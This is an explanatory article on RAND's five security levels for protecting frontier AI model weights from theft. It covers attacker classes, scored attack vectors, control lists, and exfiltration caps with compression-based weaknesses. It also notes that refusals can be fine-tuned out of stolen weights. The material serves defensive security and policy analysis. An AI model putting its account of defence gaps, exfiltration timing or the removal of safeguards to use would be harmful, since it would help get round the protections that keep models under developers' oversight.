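# RAND's security levels for AI model weights as a shared standard among AI developers

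## Model weights, their theft, and the 2024 RAND report

In May 2024 RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a five-level scale for the security of advanced AI models. The levels run from SL1, protection against amateur hackers, to SL5, protection against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The scale covers only the risk that someone copies a model's weights. AI companies and policymakers now use it as a common way to discuss security, so a company may tell the public that its security is "in line with SL3". To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what weights are, what a thief could do with them, and what kind of document RAND wrote.

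### What a thief gets

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a number that sets how strongly one acts on the other, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's answers. The final numbers are the model weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best models of its day, can fill terabytes of storage.

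Producing a model's weights is very expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the network's parts fit together, and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). The report mistakenly converts this to $0.0065 per word, which on its own figures is roughly the price of a thousand words.

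Developers enforce most restrictions on a model's use through their own servers, so a thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines avoids them. Ordinary customers send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, which lets the developer log their requests, block some of them and close accounts. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training. But anyone who holds the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing.

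A developer cannot take back a file of model weights once it has leaked. RAND counts at least one such leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports on Meta's language model in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told VentureBeat for its article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file".

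### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND chose to focus on weights over a developer's other secrets partly because losing them does so much damage and partly because a developer has a fair chance of protecting them. A file of terabytes is slow to move and conspicuous when it moves. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights in full. Staff use the model all the time, but they can do so through a software interface that passes questions in and answers out and offers no way to copy the file. The architecture is harder to protect because it is a far smaller piece of information, which an engineer can memorize, and many more people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster. Training data is also harder to control, because much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers.

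RAND returned to the comparison two years later. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the 2024 scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and experts at the authors' workshop said that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The two kinds of theft also pay off differently. A weight file gives its new owner a working model at once. A stolen technique gives nothing until somebody with enough chips, data and engineers puts it to use, but it can then improve every later model that they build. So in some respects, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, certain techniques are worth more than any single model, and a developer that guards its weights perfectly may still lose its lead. (They call the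 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to keep them apart from their own. The levels themselves are the same.)

Developers make money from a frontier model by offering it online, so they can't use the simplest defence, which is to keep the weights in a room with no outside connection. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, said in a talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, that the leading developers are essentially startups. He said they want the whole world to reach their product over the internet, so they can't isolate it the way a facility isolates a centrifuge.

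### Safety frameworks and the missing detail

By the time RAND's report came out, several developers had already promised to protect their weights in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, eleven of which cover model weight security.

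Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR surveyed, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must limit what users can get out of the model and secure its weights. The limits do little good if the weights aren't secure, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the limits.

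AI developers' early frameworks often specified the security a model needed at a given level of danger only by the class of attacker it should be safe from. RAND observed that the frameworks had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". Two companies could therefore make the same promise but mean very different things. If a company promised to keep a model safe from organised criminals, a government official could not tell whether it meant hardware login keys and a training course, or guarded data centres and a programme to catch disloyal staff.

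Existing computer security standards did not give AI developers a common definition of adequate security. The best known, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, leaves each organisation to define its own requirements, and RAND saw a general trend in that direction. This approach suits a firm that mainly risks its own money, but RAND objected that organisations left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough, which becomes a public concern when a theft would harm the public. Narrower standards, such as the US government's for cryptographic equipment, are more prescriptive, and RAND placed its own work nearer to those. It wanted, in the words of its summary, a "shared language" in which developers and policymakers could discuss threats, defences and results using the same technical definitions.

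### How RAND made the report

Sella Nevo, Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny published an interim version in 2023. It already listed ways to steal weights, about forty according to VentureBeat. RAND announced the final report on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter headed *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), and reissued it in June with acknowledgments, corrected formatting and an addition to an appendix. Nevo, Karpur, Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley of RAND wrote the final report with Lahav, who runs the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

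The report's main evidence is expert opinion. The team interviewed 32 people, according to the methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen were current senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent experts who had formerly worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by people with legitimate access. Clinton is among the experts RAND thanks by name.

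More than half of the interviewees worked or had worked for the kind of company that the scale would later measure. This was useful, since few other people know how frontier developers store and run their models, but it also gave the industry a large say in what counts as adequate security. The report gives no breakdown of which group argued for what, so readers cannot tell whether company staff made the requirements stricter or looser.

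The team built the scale in four steps from the interviews and published material. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-in. It then estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and assigned protective measures to five levels, one per class. RAND normally listed an attack only if there was evidence of its real use. It also included some that several experts vouched for without public proof, such as certain techniques of state intelligence services, and some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. To estimate feasibility, the team collected ratings, showed the experts the provisional results, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

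RAND's security levels are based on informed judgement, as the report acknowledges, rather than on experiments in which systems with different protections faced real attackers. The interviewees disagreed, at times significantly, and RAND warns that including a recommendation does not mean all of them supported it.

### What the report leaves out

The RAND report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A company could implement every measure in it and still have customers who misuse the model through the ordinary paid service. The report also excludes tampering with a model, attacks that knock it offline, the secrecy of training data and source code, and plans for limiting the harm after a theft. Its measures are for developers to take, and it does not address what governments might do to help them.

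Openly released models also fall outside RAND's scale, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Critics of the concern about weights, including the Stanford and Princeton researchers quoted by VentureBeat, said that evidence of extra risk from openly available weights was still quite limited. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to contain them. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the risks that most worried Anthropic, and Nevo said that he was concerned about future models. This disagreement is about which models deserve protection. RAND's scale does not address that question, because it assumes that somebody has already decided to protect a particular model.

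RAND says the choice of security level should depend on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. It does not say which level a particular model needs. A company that truthfully reports SL3 has therefore described its defences without establishing whether SL3 is enough for its model.

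For each security level, RAND gives a "benchmark", a set of measures it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that level's goal. RAND writes that these lists "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The lists are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not override them, and RAND expected the lists to need correction over time. Irregular's summary page, *Securing AI Model Weights*, also calls them preliminary.

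### What would make it a standard

RAND has since put the matter more boldly. The introduction to an interview with Nevo, RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), credits his work on weights with having "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". This is RAND's description of its own influence, and it uses the word loosely, for an example that others follow. In the strict sense a technical standard has four parts:

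- a written requirement, specific enough that two competent readers would look for the same thing;
- a stated scope, which fixes the systems and dangers that the requirement covers;
- a method of checking, which lays down what an examiner inspects or tests and what counts as a pass;
- a body entitled to check, with the skill and the access to do so, whose verdict other people have reason to accept.

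The last two parts allow for conformity assessment, in which a competent party checks whether a system meets a written requirement. A company can assess itself, but outsiders must then rely on the company's word for the result.

Experience in other industries suggests that verifying compliance with a security standard matters as much as the standard's text. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American schemes that hold firms to security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found four elements in them: an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, verification that firms comply, and means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent. A standard needs enforcement less than these schemes do, since firms can follow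 it voluntarily, but without verification nobody outside a firm can know whether it has done so. Mitch and colleagues sketch an industry-run scheme for AI in which a developer would register its model and submit a self-assessment, a third party would audit it, a committee would review the findings, and the certificate would go into a public register.

RAND's 2024 report provides a provisional written requirement and a clear scope. It does not set out a procedure for passing or failing a company, or appoint an examiner to do so. RAND called the task of judging which real systems conform to its security levels "challenging and even controversial".

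## How the five levels are defined and derived

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level as the protection a system needs against the category with the same number. Understanding SL3, for example, requires reading the description of OC3 first.

### Five classes of attack

RAND describes each class by the people, time, money and equipment behind a single operation. The figures are rough upper limits, so a class includes any operation comparable to its description or weaker.

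| Class | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Matching level: a system that ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no inside access | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
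| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure without inside access; or an insider's access | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
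| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of this class |

The classes sort operations, so one organisation can run operations in several of them. A skilled hacker group that sends out untargeted attacks is working at OC2, but it could reach OC3 by concentrating on one company for months. A state's routine spying belongs in OC4, and its few most important operations belong in OC5, where the budget is up to a hundred times larger. A developer's claim to be "secure against nation-states" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these classes it means. For example, an operation costing $100 million exceeds the OC4 budget, so only SL5 covers it.

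OC3 is unusual because it groups organised criminals with a company's own staff. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. The defences only partly overlap, so the SL3 control list combines both sets. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee.

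The definitions give weaker assurance as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts attackers at that level. The progression isn't quite regular, since "most" appears at SL2, drops out at SL3 and returns at SL4. Taken literally, SL3 gives more assurance against syndicates than SL2 does against lone professionals. RAND doesn't explain this, and it may be loose drafting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes and essentially the same level definitions when they extended the scale in July 2026.

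### Attack vectors and their scores

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, obtaining its login credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unusual ways into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

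The team then gave every vector five scores, one for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The team overruled experts only where known cases contradicted them, such as when an expert called an attack infeasible for attackers who had already carried it out.

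Each score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only commonly available protections, roughly those of SL1. For attacks meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps had to follow. Bribery, for example, scores 4 for OC3, which means that a crime syndicate has roughly a 60 to 80 percent chance of using a bribe to get one useful step closer to the weights at a company with basic security. The score does not estimate the syndicate's chance of stealing a frontier model.

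A reader also cannot combine the scores into a probability of theft, because some vectors are steps in the same attack, all of which must succeed, while others are alternatives, any one of which is enough. RAND is also unclear about whose chances it is estimating. A note to the score table refers to an "arbitrary actor" from each class, but the explanation after it refers to the actor in the class most capable of the attack. The two could differ a lot in a class as mixed as OC3. The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and the team marked seven of the 38 vectors as ones that could change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and five AI-specific attacks.

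### From scores to control lists

A defence against a given vector enters the scale at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector, meaning a more than 20 percent chance of success. The defence belongs in SL1 if amateurs already score that high, but can wait until SL5 if only the strongest states do. Applying this rule to all 38 vectors gives the following distribution.

| Level at which a defence first enters | Number of vectors | Example | Scores from OC1 to OC5 |
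|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| SL2 | 5 | Finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |
| SL4 | 8 | Side-channel attacks | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

Side-channel attacks show how this works. A running computer gives off physical traces, such as changes in power use, faint radio signals and sounds, and an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes use them to work out what the machine is processing. The experts scored these attacks 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, putting the chance of success at 20 percent or less even for a crime syndicate (OC3). They gave a standard state operation (OC4) a 2, or 20 to 40 percent, and a top-priority one (OC5) a 3, or 40 to 60 percent. The first score above 1 is at OC4, so the rule calls for a defence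 at SL4. The SL4 list includes protection against the simplest side-channel attacks, and the SL5 list adds more advanced protection.

A one-point change in a score can move a requirement by a whole level. If the experts had given crime syndicates a 2 for side-channel attacks, the rule would have put the defence in SL3. The experts disagreed most about this vector and one other, access to large stocks of unknown software flaws.

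The cut-off also leaves the attacker a fairly high chance of success, since a vector scored 1, which RAND describes as "likely infeasible", may still succeed almost one time in five. RAND's counts of such vectors also differ. It gives eight in the text that only OC4 or OC5 could use, and "about a dozen" in an overview figure that only states could use. The scores give nine, which are the eight that enter at SL4 plus military takeover.

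The rule explains only part of each control list. It determines when a defence should first appear, but not how strong it must be or how much stronger it should get at the next level. This matters most at SL5, where only one new vector appears but the control list adds a great deal to SL4's. RAND says its team adjusted the lists through repeated consultation with experts, who considered how measures affect one another and how many backup layers a system needs. It describes this as adaptation to feedback "rather than a strict formulaic process". For instance, the number of independent security layers goes from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. More layers help because states may know of many flaws at once that defenders don't, but the choice of eight does not come from a feasibility score.

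The scores also don't show whether each level's measures achieve its goal. The experts estimated how well attacks would work against a company with basic security, but RAND published no matching estimates for a company with the SL3 or SL4 measures in place. Its claim that each list of measures roughly achieves its level's goal therefore depends on the consultations. In their work on AI techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to judge both how feasible each attack was and how far it could be mitigated, then compared the answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is still opinion, but it tests whether a list achieves its goal more directly than anything RAND has published for model weights.

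### The goal of a level and its control list

Each level has two parts, a goal and a list of controls. The goal is that attacks of a certain class will likely fail. The controls, which RAND calls the "benchmark", are the measures meant to achieve that goal. A developer can satisfy either part without the other, but a claim to have met a level can easily conflate them.

RAND says that the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ from its list of measures for a level, and that some organisations will reach similar goals in a slightly different way. Suppose a developer keeps the only copy of a model in a guarded room with no outside connection, where a few carefully vetted employees use it. Either a syndicate with $1 million or an employee might have little chance of stealing the file. The developer could still fall short of the SL3 list, which includes everything in SL1 and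 SL2, because it has no programme that rewards outsiders for reporting software flaws.

More worryingly, a developer could put every SL3 measure in place and still lose its weights to a method that none of the experts thought of. RAND assumes that such methods exist, especially among states, and gives several reasons why its estimates may be too low. Location could also leave one developer further from the same security goal than another with identical controls. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND expects weights to be significantly harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

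RAND suggests using the lists to find out whether an organisation *consistently* falls short of what experts expect at a level. A single missing measure may mean little if something else does the same job. But extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, since excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer. A developer that says its security is "in line with SL3" could mean that it has the listed measures, which someone with access could check item by item, or that it expects an attack by a syndicate to fail, which a complete checklist does not prove.

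### One attempt and many

Any prediction about attackers also depends on how often they try. RAND warns that its scores describe one operation and that the overall chance of a success is higher if many take place. A made-up example shows how much higher. Assume that a system is good enough for each attempt to fail with a probability of 0.95, and that twenty attempts are independent of one another. All twenty fail with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

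1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64 percent.

One successful attempt is enough, because a developer cannot recall a stolen file. To bring the total risk from twenty attempts down to 5 percent, a system would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 0.997, letting through roughly one in 390. This is much harder than stopping each attempt with a probability of 0.95, yet "can likely thwart" could fairly describe a system that meets either target.

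Real attempts are not independent. If all twenty attackers rely on the same technique, a system that resists it will stop them all, so the total risk is lower than 64 percent. A patient attacker who learns from each failure raises the risk. The 64 percent figure therefore illustrates the problem but is not an estimate of any actual developer's risk.

None of the level definitions gives a probability of success, a number of attempts or a period of time. This omission matters most at SL4. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Those operations are spread over many targets, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many are aimed at AI companies, but a system that stops "most" of the operations against it may still let one through. Two developers could both claim SL4 in good faith when one means that a typical operation will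 probably fail and the other means that its weights will probably still be safe in five years.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts agreed less about the higher levels. RAND reports that they largely converged on the control lists for SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they disagreed about details. Some wanted the list slightly stricter or looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basic idea. Some thought the SL3 list was already enough to stop every class of attacker, including the most capable states, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

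If the first group is right, a developer that goes beyond SL3 gets very little for its money. If the second is right, a developer could complete the whole SL5 list and still not reach its goal. RAND took a position between them. It kept five levels but said that SL5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. A later draft standard tries to specify SL5's requirements in detail. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view, so readers can't tell whether the extreme positions came from one expert or many.

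Some of the experts' sharpest disagreements were over measures that would slow a company down. Several insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access is cut drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also agreed more easily on which measures to list than on which mattered most. This weakens any claim based on the share of a list that a developer has completed. A developer with 90 percent of the SL3 measures may lack the most important one, and experts would not agree on which one that is.

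Part of the disagreement probably comes from unequal access to evidence. The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking, which has a long public record, but much more on spying, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers. Many of the national security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. An expert who works only from published cases will therefore rate such attacks as rarer. None of the experts had enough evidence on attacks specific to AI, and most agreed that the uncertainty was large. Their views on extracting a model's weights through ordinary queries ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible".

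The 2026 workshop on AI techniques supports this explanation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 participants, who again agreed on the first two levels. Some participants with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. A panel's make-up may therefore affect where the upper levels are set. Professionals agree fairly firmly on the definitions of SL1 and SL2 and approximately on SL3, while SL4 and SL5 represent RAND's compromise in an unresolved dispute.

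### Similar names and different designs

The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets each organisation set its own requirements, whereas RAND fixes five goals in advance and suggests measures for each. RAND warns that an organisation can follow a flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure, and that one following a detailed list may focus on the list instead of its own weak points. Organisations can use the two frameworks together, and RAND includes a table matching its categories of measures to NIST's for readers who already use the NIST framework.

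ISA/IEC 62443 is closer to RAND's scale and easier to confuse with it. This series of standards covers the security of industrial automation and control systems, such as those in factories and power plants. Like RAND's, its security levels are abbreviated "SL" and rise with the strength of the attacker. They run from SL1, for casual or accidental misuse, to SL4, for sophisticated, well-resourced attacks. RAND cites the series as an example of a standard that can be concrete because the systems it covers have so much in common.

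The same label means different things on the two scales. An engineer from a power company may take "SL4" to mean the highest level, as it does in the industrial standard, but it is the second highest of RAND's five levels, which concern only the theft of model weights. The industrial standard also distinguishes the level an operator is aiming for, the level its equipment can support and the level the finished system has achieved. RAND has no terms for these distinctions, so "SL3" in an AI company's statement could describe a goal or a level already achieved.

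A RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adds another scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the protection of AI techniques. They point out that a developer might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques. If a developer reports a level without naming the scale and the asset, readers have to guess both.

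## What a system must have in place at each level

Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it, and SL3 alone adds about 40. The controls apply wherever the developer uses the model, including training, research and the public service. The table shows five kinds of control at each level, along with the number of independent security layers, which RAND introduces at SL3.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
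|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Mainly cloud servers, with encryption | Servers only, never laptops | A few central locations, dedicated machines | Separate protected setup, output capped in hardware | Fully isolated network or special sealed devices |
| Access | Relevant staff, with a log | Relevant staff, with hardware login keys | Narrow interfaces for limited numbers of people | Special-purpose hardware at every outside connection | Nobody works on the system alone |
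| Staff | Training on joining | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Background checks and an insider programme | Vetting modelled on nuclear weapons work | Personal protection for key people |
| Suppliers | Reputation check on central software | Security review of new vendors | Suppliers with access match the developer's security | Approved applications only, audited hardware code | In-house or exceptionally trusted sources |
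| Testing | Yearly internal review | Outside penetration test | Elite outside team with inside access | Repeated attempts to smuggle data out | Permanent team hunting unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | None specified | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### Where the developer keeps the weights

At SL1, a developer can keep its weights mainly on servers rented from an ordinary cloud provider, as long as it encrypts the weights and logs who opens them. At SL2, it keeps them off laptops, uses stronger encryption and holds the keys in a dedicated system. RAND's summary of SL2 also calls it critical to gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, but the detailed list allows untracked copies on other internal servers if the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them.

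At SL3, the developer must keep the weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers can't make their own copies. The machines there can't run less secure software or host other tenants, which rules out ordinary shared cloud servers. Anyone entering from the street must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards also sweep the building for intruders, perhaps hourly, and for hidden devices, perhaps monthly.

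At SL4, a developer keeps each copy of the weights in a "protected setup", which can be a single server or a whole data centre, with a few defined connections to the outside. Staff keep the equipment away from untrusted devices and out of sight of windows, and remove parts it doesn't need, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these conditions, though a more specialised service might. At SL5, the developer either isolates the network completely or locks the weights inside a type of sealed device that RAND had never seen built.

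### Who can reach the weights, and how

The SL1 and SL2 requirements restrict who may use the weights much more than what those people can do with them. An SL2 developer limits access to relevant staff, which can include the whole development team. Staff must log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who they are, but an engineer with authorized access could still copy the weights.

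At SL3 even authorised staff lose the ability to read the weights directly. They work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds:

- The security team certifies a few software functions as hard to abuse. Customers, for example, send in text and get back only the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that lets out only a trickle of data.
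- Engineers work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and security staff make sure that no storage device goes in or out.

Certifying a function is difficult because even one that reads a single number from the weights lets a thief collect them all by calling it repeatedly. The list also allows at most 100 people to use the server with restricted output, 50 to use the isolated room, and 20 to make copies. These limits are well above the low tens that some interviewed experts insisted on. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

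The SL3 list also requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4 the developer adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight. SL4 also requires all traffic in and out of the protected setup to pass through simple special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. At SL5 nobody may work on the system alone, and lost keys can't be recovered, so staff who lose a key also lose the data it protects.

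### Protecting the weights while the model runs

Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing the data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read, even with administrator privileges.

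RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, where the key that decrypts the weights must originate inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and never leave it. The TEE may run only specified code that has been audited and cryptographically signed, and that code may output only the model's answer. The hardware must also withstand physical attack. RAND noted that confidential computing on the graphics processors of the time did not meet this last condition.

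The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was a strategic next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The SL4 list therefore includes it only "when available". Under that wording, one developer might omit it because no product meets every condition, while another might install an imperfect product and count the measure as done. A developer claiming SL4 should specify which it did.

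### Staff, suppliers and tests

Staff measures at the first two levels are mostly training. SL2 adds drills in which the security team sends employees phishing emails to see who falls for them. SL3 is a large step up because it adds an insider threat programme. The developer checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and gives everyone a way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest.

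At SL4, RAND borrows from the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. Staff with direct access to the weights accept some monitoring, and the developer also vets its investors, since a foreign state could use its stake in the company to press for access. SL5 adds bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make extortion harder.

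Requirements for suppliers and their software also become stricter at higher levels. An SL1 developer looks into the reputation of important software before adopting it. At SL3, any supplier that could access sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer. At SL4, only approved applications may run on machines with access. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other pieces of software. The developer would then have to secure them at great effort or write its own. At SL5, all software must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.

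Testing starts with a yearly internal review. At SL2 an accredited outside firm must carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, before the developer considers the system secure. For the much tougher SL3 test, the developer hires an elite team, pays for complicated attacks and gives the team the system's design, its code and an employee's login. At SL4 the developer also tests the isolation of the protected setup by planting software in it that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. By SL5 a permanent team searches for unreported flaws.

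### Independent layers

RAND defines independent layers as defences that should each hold even if all the others have completely failed. Two locks that open with the same administrator's password therefore count as one layer. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they count it as a failure of the system's security, even though a thief would still have to get past the others.

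An invented example shows why independence matters. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of defeating any one layer, and the layers are independent. The chance of getting through two layers is 0.3², or 9 percent. For four layers it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, and for eight it is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007 percent. But if all eight rely on the same chip, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of having tampered with it, the chance of theft is at least 5 percent, however many layers rely on that chip.

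RAND doesn't specify what the two, four or eight layers should be. A security team can easily list eight defences but will find it much harder to show that they share no supplier, password or administrator.

### How fast a stolen file could leave

Weight files are so large that a low enough cap on the speed of outgoing data can stop a thief from getting one out in a useful time, however they broke in. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such a cap might hold even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model. At SL4, RAND wants the cap built into the hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity, and applied to all of a protected setup's network connections together.

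The time needed to steal a model's weights over a network is the size of the file divided by the outgoing rate. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so the theft would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. RAND's example of a suitable cap, 5 percent of the weights a year, would limit the outgoing rate for this file to about 25 kilobits a second, and the theft would take 20 years.

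The interviewed experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and would barely interfere with legitimate use, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

The doubts about effectiveness have since grown stronger. RAND pointed out that a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work decently with only 4 bits per weight, and part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real size. Brown (2026) found that this margin may be too small, because an attacker who relaxes the usual constraints on decompression could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with minimal trade-offs. For the 2-terabyte file, those factors give the following times.

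| Outgoing rate | Whole file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |

In the worst case, the security team has less than two days under a cap of 1 megabit a second, though that cap looks safe for the whole file, and ten weeks under the 5 percent cap. If the developer follows RAND's advice and sets the cap at 5 percent of a tenth of the file, the team has two years in the worst case.

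A cap also has to cover every route by which data can leave. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, distinguishes the main network, the management network that technicians use to maintain the machines, and covert channels. A strict limit on the main network does little good if data can still leave freely through the management network.

The objection about cost depends on how much data the developer must send out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying a paper by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits a second. A single cap loose enough for this traffic would let a thief send out the 2-terabyte file in about two days. A setup under the 5 percent cap could send out only about 270 megabytes a day, less than a three-thousandth of OpenAI's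 estimated output. A developer could spread its customers over many setups, each with its own cap, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the file from each.

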